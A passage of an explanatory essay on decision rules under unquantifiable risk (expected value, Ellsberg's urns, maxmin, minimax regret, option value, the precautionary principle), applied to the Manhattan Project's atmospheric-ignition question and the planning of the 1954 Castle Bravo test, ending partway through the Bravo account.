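# Decision-Making Under Incalculable Risk in High-Stakes Technology Development

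## Risk, uncertainty and the rules for deciding under each

Decision-making under incalculable risk means choosing whether to go ahead with a project when nobody can establish, with the methods available at the time, how likely it is to end in disaster. New technology regularly creates such risks. The first atomic bomb had no predecessors whose failures anyone could count, and much the same is true of a spacecraft with two dozen flights behind it, a laboratory that alters a dangerous virus, or an AI system more capable than all earlier ones. People must still decide whether to proceed, and economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so, which can give opposite answers to the same case.

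Suppose a project will bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if disaster follows, while abandoning it brings 0. (The units could be money or anything else, so long as twice the number means twice as good or twice as bad.) The most familiar way to choose is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p. This is zero when p is 10/1,010, or about 1%, and proceeding is better than abandoning only if p is below that break-even point. Now suppose that specialists disagree about p, and the estimates they seriously defend range from 0.01% to 5%. The expected value of proceeding is about +9.9 at the lowest estimate and −40.5 at the highest, and nobody can say whether the true probability is above or below the break-even point.

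### Knight's distinction and Savage's reply

The standard terms come from the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) sorted probabilities into three kinds. A gambler can work out the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer cannot do that for fires, but can count how many houses of a certain type burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar situations to tabulate, and so relies on an estimate. Knight used "risk" for the first two situations, where people know the probabilities or can estimate them reliably, and "uncertainty" for the third. He thought cases ranged gradually from insurance classes with plentiful data to wholly unique exercises of judgment, with no sharp border between risk and uncertainty.

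The distinction mattered to Knight because a business can reduce risk by pooling. An insurer that covers enough similar houses can treat fires as a predictable annual cost. Knight's other ways of coping included spreading a loss over many people, gaining more control over events, predicting them better, and choosing lines of work with less uncertainty. Pooling and spreading don't work for a single project whose failure would harm everyone at once, because there is no second project to average with and nobody outside the loss to share it. The remaining options are to control the danger, learn more about it, or do something else.

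Knight also conceded that when a decision concerns a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act, and later writers used this concession against him. In such a case, he wrote, the person deciding turns an opinion into something like a fraction, successes out of total trials, and treats it like any other probability.

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on much the same idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He set out seven postulates for consistent preferences among bets and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as though maximising expected utility (expected value, with each outcome scored by how much the chooser cares about it) on one particular set of probabilities. An observer can infer those probabilities from the person's choices. In the worked case, a director who proceeds acts as though the probability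 of disaster were below 1%, and one who abandons acts as though it were above, even if the director insists that the probability is unknowable. This is the strongest argument against treating Knight's uncertainty as a separate category, but it holds only if a sensible person must accept the postulates.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, looked for sensible people who would not accept Savage's axioms. Ellsberg (1961) began *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* by acknowledging how sceptical economists had become of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 had found it unclear how much the distinction gained. Then he described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball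 pays $100.

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown one, and they had the same preference when betting on black. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is less than 50% likely in that urn, and the second implies the same of black, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

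A second version uses one urn and shows which of Savage's postulates people violate. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people chose A over B and D over C. Yet A and B pay the same if yellow comes up, and so do C and D. Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", if two bets pay the same in some event, the amount they pay in that event should not affect the choice between them. Without the yellow column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

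This was weak evidence about people in general. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences, with no money at stake, because he wanted people who would stand by their choices after reflection. Some, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the postulates. Others violated them and stood by their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg tested him in 1958. A minority deliberately chose the unknown odds, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. Laboratory experiments from 1964 onwards found that the majority's preference for known odds was frequent and systematic. Many people, in Ellsberg's summary, choose as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest.

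Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had been drawn to the majority answer and was embarrassed by it, argued against it using a coin toss. One package gives A on heads and D on tails, and the other gives B on heads and C on tails. Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should prefer the first package, yet both pay $100 with a probability of exactly one half, whichever colour is drawn. Ellsberg replied that the coin had changed the choice. His reply has some merit, because the coin works as a hedge when the unknown parts of the two bets in each package offset each other. The project has no second bet to offset its unknown risk. Tossing a coin between proceeding and abandoning only halves the exposure, and at a 5% probability of disaster the toss is still worth −20.25, compared with 0 for abandoning outright.

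### "Calculated risk" at Midway

People were making decisions under uncertainty before there was a theory of how to do it. Just before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told his two carrier commanders to follow "the principle of calculated risk". According to the defence website 19FortyFive, he told them to interpret this as "the avoidance of exposure of your force to attack by superior enemy forces" unless they had a good prospect of inflicting greater damage in return. The phrase may be older, but this is its best-known early use. Nimitz used it much as people do now, to mean a danger that someone accepts deliberately because the expected gain seems greater, whether or not anyone has worked out a figure.

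Nimitz set a condition but no number, unlike the physicist Arthur Compton, who later recalled a numerical threshold for the first atomic bomb. The condition resembles an expected-value comparison of damage dealt against damage suffered, made by the commander's judgment instead of arithmetic. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, says the wording left no doubt about what level of risk was acceptable. That seems generous, since two competent admirals could attach quite different odds to "good prospect". The order did settle who would judge and what they had to compare, and it left them free to decline battle.

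It also did not ensure that the judgment would be sound. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 006*, exceptional intelligence about the Japanese plan gave Nimitz good reason to expect a reasonable chance of success, and he was not staking his carriers on a desperate gamble. But it adds that he, like almost everyone in the US Navy, overestimated American skill. A commander can apply such a condition faithfully and still rely on a wrong estimate, and a victory will not reveal the mistake.

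### Expected value and its rivals

Expected value works well when there is a single probability to use. When there is only a range, the chooser has to pick a point within it, and that choice can determine whether proceeding looks worthwhile. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, which makes proceeding worth −15.3. But estimates that differ by a factor of 500 are more naturally averaged on a logarithmic scale, and that midpoint is about 0.22%, which makes proceeding worth +7.7. Neither average is more correct as the middle of the range. The difficulty grows with the stakes. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would fall to about one in 100,000, and hardly any evidence can distinguish a chance slightly above that from one slightly below.

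A second complaint is that averages suit repeated choices, and nobody repeats a choice that may end in ruin. Knight himself treated decisions that stake a person's whole fortune or life as a separate case. The usual reply draws on Savage, whose proof does not involve repetition, and adds that a chooser who dreads the disaster more than −1,000 conveys can enter a larger loss. This answers the complaint about repetition, but it doesn't help a chooser who is told there must be a probability and has no idea which one to use.

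Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two theorists at Tel Aviv University, dropped the insistence. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, let the chooser hold a whole set C of probability distributions. For each option the chooser computes the expected utility under every distribution in C, keeps the lowest, and then takes the option whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, f is at least as good as g exactly when

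min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

where u is the utility of an outcome and E_P is the average under distribution P. With 50 red balls out of 100 known in one urn and anything from 0 to 100 possible in the other, a bet on either colour is worth $50 from the first urn and $0 from the second, if utility is simply money. Ellsberg's majority pattern follows at once.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule the same sort of foundation as Savage's, showing that it follows from a short list of postulates. They weakened one classical postulate and added a new one. The classical independence postulate requires that blending two options with any third option never reverses the preference between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option is a sure thing, because the stronger version ignores hedging. Their new postulate, uncertainty aversion, requires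 that if two options are equally good, a blend of them is at least as good as either. Raiffa's coin produces such a blend, and here it is a reason to value hedges.

In the worked case, maxmin leads to abandoning the project, since 0 beats −40.5. The standard objection is that a single pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. If the gain were 50 instead of 10, proceeding would be worth almost +50 on the lowest estimate of the risk and −2.5 on the highest, and maxmin would still lead to abandoning. The choice of which estimates to include matters just as much. The original project would have passed if the specialists' highest estimate had been 0.9% and failed if it had been 1.1%, so whoever decides which estimates are respectable in effect decides whether the project proceeds.

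One answer is to include only plausible distributions in C, so that the argument is about the evidence for the high estimates, as it should be. Another is to soften the rule, as Ellsberg had proposed, by weighting the chooser's best estimate by the confidence placed in it and giving the remaining weight to the worst case. Under this rule, if the best estimate is 0.22%, a chooser should proceed only when that confidence exceeds about 84%. This seems closer to how careful people reason, though it replaces one unknown number with another, the level of confidence.

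In 1951 Savage proposed a different rule, minimax regret, for choosers with no information about probabilities. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The chooser takes the option with the smallest maximum regret. Proceeding with the project has a regret of 1,000 if disaster follows, while abandoning it has a regret of 10 if it would have been safe, so the chooser abandons it.

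Under minimax regret, adding an option that is not itself chosen can change which of the others is. Suppose someone adds a reckless, faster version of the project, which pays 2,000 if safe and −5,000 if disaster follows. Its maximum regret is 5,000, so it is not chosen. But the maximum regret of abandoning the project rises to 2,000, the payoff forgone if the faster version would have been safe, while that of the original project rises only to 1,990. The original project is now chosen. A defender of the rule can say that the forgone 2,000 is a real loss once the faster version is available. Even so, the project's advocates could exploit this weakness in an organisation where they write the list of options.

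### Buying information before deciding

All these calculations assume that the director must proceed now or not at all. Suppose a test could reveal the outcome in advance but would reduce the payoff by 2. The director runs the test and proceeds only if it shows that the project is safe. The payoff is then +8 if the project is safe and −2 if it is not.

| Option | If safe | If disaster would follow | Expected value at 0.01% | Expected value at 5% | Maximum regret |
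|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed at once | +10 | −1,000 | +9.9 | −40.5 | 1,000 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Test first | +8 | −2 | +8.0 | +7.5 | 2 |

The expected value of testing is at least +7.5 over the whole range, so testing is the best choice under both maxmin and minimax regret. An expected-value maximiser would also test unless convinced that the probability of disaster is under 0.2%, which would make the test's benefit too small to justify it. The rules now mostly agree, even though the probability is still unsettled.

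Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed it for wilderness development, where a valley once flooded or built over stays that way. They called it quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It does not require risk aversion, because even someone who cares only about the average outcome will give up some immediate benefit to wait if waiting is informative.

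The argument most often fails on that last condition. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anyone develops. This is reasonable for a wilderness, but much of the relevant knowledge about a machine that nobody has built may come only from building it, and then delay has drawbacks and yields little information. The response is to look for a step that is small enough to reverse but still informative, such as a scale model or a trial under containment. Whether such a step exists depends on the project.

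The test in the example was also perfect. If it misses a fraction m of disasters, the expected value of testing first, at a 5% probability of disaster, falls to 7.5 − 50m. In the worst case, testing first is therefore worse than abandoning if the test misses more than 15% of disasters. The miss rate is usually an estimate too, and is subject to argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind a safety claim is mistaken.

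### The precautionary principle

Outside economics, the best-known guide for such cases is the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger forms. Almost everyone can accept the weak form, that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off measures against it. On the strong form, if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that a principle of this kind defeats itself, because we also cannot rule out that the preventive measures will lead to catastrophe in the long run.

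The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to save the principle by narrowing it. His "core" version directs the chooser to take the option with the best worst outcome, on conditions that he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- the chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to distrust those on hand;
- the chooser cares relatively little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option secures;
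- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic ones.

This principle calls for abandoning the project if the loss of 1,000 is intolerable and the gain of 10 is a convenience. If the gain stands for a treatment that thousands of patients need, the second condition fails, so the principle does not apply and cannot justify a ban.

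The condition that outcomes be realistic answers Manson's objection because it excludes far-fetched catastrophes on both sides. The philosopher Hopster notes that other writers have added similar filters under other names; Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement". Calling an outcome unrealistic is still a judgment about likelihood, but a much coarser one than estimating a probability. Physicists can dismiss a scenario that breaks a well-tested conservation law without being able to say whether some other scenario has a chance of 0.01% or 5%.

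*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the whole project, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that such practices cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger. This argument weakens the claim to have found the core of precaution, but it is a much weaker objection to using the four conditions as a checklist. Other critics grant that the narrowed principle escapes the contradiction but object that few of the disputes in which people invoke precaution satisfy its conditions. That objection is serious for high-stakes technology. The principle gives clear advice when the cautious option is safe, as in the example, where abandoning always brings 0. But if abandoning might also end in a loss of 1,000, because a war goes on longer or a less careful rival builds the same thing, both options have the same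 worst outcome, and someone who compares only worst outcomes has no reason to prefer either.

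## The Manhattan Project and the fear of igniting the atmosphere, 1942–1946

In 1942, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They also worried that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first if they stopped. They kept working on the bomb while they studied the danger, and eventually produced a bounding argument, which shows that the harm would not occur even if every unknown quantity had its worst plausible value.

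### From Berkeley to the Trinity test

A small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller, one of the group, was already thinking about a larger weapon, the "Super". In this weapon, the heat of a fission bomb would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a vessel of deuterium (heavy hydrogen). *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the science journalist Horgan, contains the transcript of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, recalled Teller asking what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two colliding nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding nitrogen enough for it to fuse too, the reaction could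 spread through the atmosphere.

Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a long train journey to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and was staying at a lakeside house. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date the trip to the summer of 1942, as Bethe did. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer made the trip from Los Alamos in July 1943. That is hard to reconcile with Bethe's memory that the question arose at Berkeley and that he had his answer by the time Oppenheimer came back.

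Bethe had asked whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both are positively charged, could get close enough to react. He told Horgan that he found it "incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and then Oppenheimer soon agreed. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus cites, he said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

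Compton and Oppenheimer had meanwhile decided at the lake to press ahead with the bomb and work out the danger as they went. Designing the bomb and refining its fuel carried no risk of ignition until a detonation, which was a long way off. According to *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), Los Alamos had about two years before enough uranium or plutonium for an explosion would arrive. After that, every month of delay counted as a loss to the war. The physicists could therefore follow the "test first" strategy, using a calculation as the test. They had two years to study ignition with almost no delay to the bomb, and they could still call off the detonation.

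The weakness of such a plan is that stopping becomes harder as more money is spent. By 1945 the project had spent about $2 billion and employed more than 125,000 people, according to figures Michael Wiescher gave in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024). Nobody can say whether its leaders would have cancelled the test over a doubtful calculation, because they never faced one.

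The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Shortly beforehand, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, which Bethe understood as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. The flash was so much longer and brighter than James Conant, one of the senior administrators, had expected that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

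### What the physicists had calculated by July 1945

People usually cite Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, as proof of safety. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it cannot have reassured anyone at the test. The evidence for the earlier work is thinner. Bethe made his estimates in 1942. Teller then put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, which Bethe remembered as resulting in "one or two very good papers". One of these may be a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which historians know from references to it.

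The fullest account of the early work comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who place it in "the early period of the project". The physicists assumed that only the most energetic of the possible nitrogen reactions would occur, and that it would occur as often as theory allowed. They found that the air would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature. At a temperature of 3 million electronvolts (3 MeV, or about 35 billion degrees), the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the estimated starting temperature of the deuterium reaction, and even further above that of a fission bomb. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that "science and common sense" had ruled out ignition.

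That is good evidence that a bounding argument existed before the test, though the history dates from 1946 and 1947, when LA-602 was new, and the report may have influenced its confidence. In October 1945, closer to the test, Teller wrote to Fermi that he saw not the remotest possibility that even a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He thought the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making the present look safe by comparison with the past, but he was also conceding that his own earlier work had been less certain.

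Wiescher and Langanke point out that in July 1945 there were no experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and conclude that the physicists could not have called ignition impossible. Bethe insisted in 1991 that it had been "absolutely clear" before the test that ignition could not happen. In a comment included in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down the concern of 1945. Most likely, the leading theorists considered ignition ruled out by their best theory, but no experiment had yet tested that theory for nitrogen fusion.

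### The energy balance in LA-602

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared these two rates at every temperature. Because so much was uncertain, their stated policy was "exaggerating the dangers" at any questionable point.

The three physicists first focused on reactions between nitrogen nuclei, because nitrogen makes up most of the air and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or the rare gases, so they can release more energy. They looked separately at reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, since an explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam, and found that these could not add much. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways. The physicists assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most dangerous realistic outcome, which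 produces a magnesium nucleus and a fast alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

They then needed the reaction's cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Having no measurement, they took the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounts to saying that any two nuclei that touch will fuse. They ran the calculation twice. In one version the cross-section stayed at 2 barns at all energies. In the other it shrank for slower collisions, since nuclei without enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which is rare at low energies. The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is

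G = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the cross-section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and the brackets denote an average over all collisions at a given temperature. The ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

The losses occur because electrons radiate energy away. At these temperatures, the atoms of the air are split into nuclei and free electrons. Fusion products transfer energy quickly to other nuclei, which have similar mass, and more slowly to the much lighter electrons. The electrons soon radiate this energy as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated the electron temperature at which electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it, which gave them the loss rate,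 L.

The safety factor is the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, L/G. A value below 1 would mean the reaction could sustain itself. At low temperatures the factor is very large, because hardly any nuclei collide hard enough to fuse. It falls as the air gets hotter and the gain rises relative to the loss, and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV.

| Temperature | In degrees (approx.) | What it corresponds to |
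|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of electronvolts | A few million | Air that a bomb has heated, according to Wiescher and Langanke |
| 35,000 electronvolts | 400 million | Early estimate for igniting deuterium |
| 3 MeV | 35 billion | Losses 60 times the gains, in the early calculations that Hawkins and colleagues describe |
| Just above 10 MeV | Over 116 billion | Losses 1.6 times the gains, the minimum in LA-602 |

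A margin of 1.6 is uncomfortably small when an error could end life on Earth, and according to Wellerstein the three physicists thought so too, given the uncertainties. The first of their two further arguments was that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. In a small volume the alpha particles would fly out and take their energy with them, so the hot region had to be at least 57 metres in radius, the distance such a particle travels in air. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% of it to be usable. The Trinity bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of little more than a kilogram, roughly 100 million times too little.

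The other argument applied even to a bomb of the necessary size. In a large enough mass of hot air, X-rays would collide with electrons and pick up energy from them, an effect called inverse Compton scattering, after Compton's earlier work on collisions between light and electrons. The electrons would then lose energy even faster, and the fire would go out within a few hundred metres. Wiescher and Langanke quote the summary of LA-602 only up to its remark about much larger bombs, and read it as leaving open the danger from such bombs. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also includes the next sentence, which states that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction impossible even then.

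### How the argument could have failed

A bounding argument doesn't require probabilities, so it suits a case like this one. But it works only if the bounds are true limits and the list of mechanisms is complete.

The cross-section was the most important assumed value. The energy gain is proportional to it, so a cross-section of about 3.2 barns, 1.6 times the geometric value, would have eliminated the main margin at 10 MeV and left only the arguments about bomb size and Compton scattering. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure this and similar reactions. Wiescher and Langanke relate that, for security reasons, Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters were not told why the data were wanted. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the true margin was larger than the calculated one. If the measured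 cross-section had exceeded the supposed maximum, the error would have been discovered only after nuclear weapons had already been detonated.

A physicist could also object that radiation doesn't always escape. The Trinity fireball was opaque for its first few milliseconds and trapped its own radiation, and according to Wiescher, ignition would have been most likely then. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller answered that the energy loss persists even when the X-rays stay inside the hot volume, because they have to fill it, and at such temperatures this takes vastly more energy than fusion could supply.

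Completeness is harder to establish. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised the difficulty with Bethe in March 1946, before an underwater bomb test. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that even the best mind lacks the imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory". LA-602 concedes part of this. Its closing paragraphs mention a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself, and add that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Its final sentence gives "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" as reasons for further work. The report's summary uses the word "impossible", whereas its conclusion says only that it would be "unreasonable to expect"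 the reaction to spread.

They did miss a reaction. A nuclear explosion releases many neutrons, and nitrogen that absorbs one turns into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite the atmosphere, so missing it did not affect their answer about ignition. But by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke report. A sound argument against one catastrophe does not rule out other consequences of the same explosion. The 1954 Castle Bravo test, for example, did not ignite the atmosphere, but its yield far exceeded the forecast.

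Scientists later did the recommended further work. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller had Gregory Breit's group redo the analysis from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to make the Earth burn. They found that it would require oceans with twenty times more deuterium than they contain and a bomb of many millions of megatons. These analyses are much stronger evidence of safety than the planet's survival after Trinity, because a single safe test would be almost as likely if the chance of ignition had been one in a thousand as if it had been zero.

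### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 remained secret until the 1970s. The public learned of the fear from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In the passage that Inside Science reproduces, Buck reported that Compton would not have gone ahead if calculations had shown a chance of more than about three in a million that the explosion would vaporise the Earth. By her account, the calculated figure was "slightly less", and the project continued.

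Horgan's later version has Compton calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower than Buck's figure, and mentions no threshold. Since Buck's own words survive, "one in three million" is probably a slip. H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, treating it as a probability that the bomb's makers had accepted. Bethe replied in the same journal that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

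There are good reasons to doubt her account. The science writer Philip Ball observes in Nautilus that many of Compton's remarks in the article match his memoir of 1956, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's. If so, Compton was in no position to compare a result with a threshold. (Bethe's memory was not perfect either, as he placed the interview in the late 1940s.)

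It is also unclear which calculation could have produced the number. LA-602 gives ratios of energy loss to energy gain, as does the official history in its passage on ignition. To get from "losses are 60 times the gains" to a probability of "three in a million", someone would have to estimate how likely it is that the true reaction rate is 60 times the supposed maximum, or that the theory behind the maximum is wrong. No one had the data to estimate this, and a claim that the probability was slightly below three in a million, rather than slightly above, implies a precision that was not possible.

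Even so, Compton and Bethe may not have been contradicting each other. Bethe was talking about the physical world, where the composition of air and the laws of physics determine whether a bomb can ignite the atmosphere. If it can't, a million tests would produce no disasters. Compton, if he said anything like what Buck reported, was talking about how sure people were. The millionth digit of pi is also fixed, but someone who hasn't looked it up can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is 7. On this reading, the three in a million would measure the argument error in the physicists' reasoning.

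In that sense the chance in 1945 was above zero, whatever Bethe thought thirty years later. Teller's request for a new analysis in 1951 makes sense if he was nearly certain and thought another check would take little effort. But Bethe was right to reject the figure as an estimate, because the physicists could not calculate the remaining risk of ignition, even though they had excellent grounds for thinking it very small.

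The three-in-a-million figure makes better sense as a threshold, because people can choose an acceptable risk without being able to calculate the actual one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing more people than that on an ordinary day. But this counts only people alive at the time, and anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born would want a far lower threshold. Buck's article does not explain why Compton chose three in a million, but later writers have still proposed a "Compton constant" for AI.

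### The German bomb as a reason to proceed

The other argument for going on was that Germany might build the bomb first. Nautilus says this is why Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had no option but to continue. Yet Buck quotes Compton as saying, of the same conversation, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That seems to mean the threat of a German bomb could not justify taking the risk.

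Compton's remark and the threshold are compatible if the remark compares outcomes and the threshold limits probability. Suppose that stopping would have raised the probability of a German victory by ten percentage points, and that continuing carried a three-in-a-million chance of extinction. By expected value, continuing was right as long as extinction was less than about 33,000 times as bad as a German victory. Someone could think extinction much worse than Nazi rule and still accept that risk. But at a 1% chance of extinction, continuing was right only if extinction was less than ten times as bad. The German threat could therefore justify a tiny risk of ignition but not a substantial one, so the decision still depended on the physics. Taken literally, however, Compton's refusal to "run the chance" rules out any risk of extinction and conflicts with any threshold above zero.

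The argument also depended on Germany being close to a bomb, which it was not. By 1942 Germany had mostly given up trying to build one, largely for logistical reasons, according to Inside Science. The Americans did not know this, or that the Germans had shared their fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a planet that might become "a glowing star". Ball does not think this fear is why the German project faded. German scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets.

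Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, so the German threat had ended before there was any risk of ignition. That risk came only from the test and later detonations, not from the three years of work that the threat had justified. By July the physicists considered ignition ruled out and had no reason to weigh the risk again. If they had still been in doubt, they would have had to justify the test by the war against Japan, a justification Compton and Oppenheimer had not discussed at the lake.

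## Castle Bravo and Starfish Prime: nuclear tests whose effects exceeded the forecast

The argument that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere was correct, but the same weapons programme later made wrong forecasts. On 1 March 1954, the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo spread dangerous fallout (radioactive debris that drops back to the ground) over inhabited Pacific islands. On 9 July 1962, a test in space, Starfish Prime, created a radiation belt around the Earth that ruined satellites. Capable people had considered both dangers in advance, and they had data from earlier tests.

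### The decision to fire Castle Bravo

Joint Task Force Seven, a military and civilian organisation under Major General Percy Clarkson, carried out the Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 6 million tons of TNT, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen explains that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and that the one its designers expected to be inert also reacted.

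In *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, Thomas Kunkle and Byron Ristvet (2013) do not blame the disaster on the designers' mistake about the lithium. Eleven days before the test, the designers had sent the task force a maximum yield to use for safety planning, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. The task force's rule was to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, privately suspected an even higher maximum and set the distances for aircraft accordingly, which may have saved lives. The precautions against the blast therefore worked despite the designers' mistake.

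Before Mike, a 1952 test at the neighbouring atoll of Eniwetok, the authorities moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship as a precaution against fallout. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons against a forecast of 10, but scientists found hardly any fallout and could account for only about 5% of the debris. The precautions now looked excessive and budgets were shrinking, so planners decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders in 1954, on the condition that the commander fire only on the understanding that populated islands would face no health hazard.

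At the midnight briefing before Bravo, the winds between 5,000 and 15,000 feet were too light and variable to have a clear direction, so the staff assumed the worst case, a 10-knot wind from the west. The resulting plot pointed towards Rongelap and Rongerik atolls, more than 100 miles to the east. *The Bravo Accident*, a historical account, reports that the staff still judged the atolls safe because they expected the debris to take 12 to 15 hours to get there and to decay to safe levels by then. Two hours before the test the forecast had not changed, and Clarkson confirmed his order to fire at 6:45 a.m.

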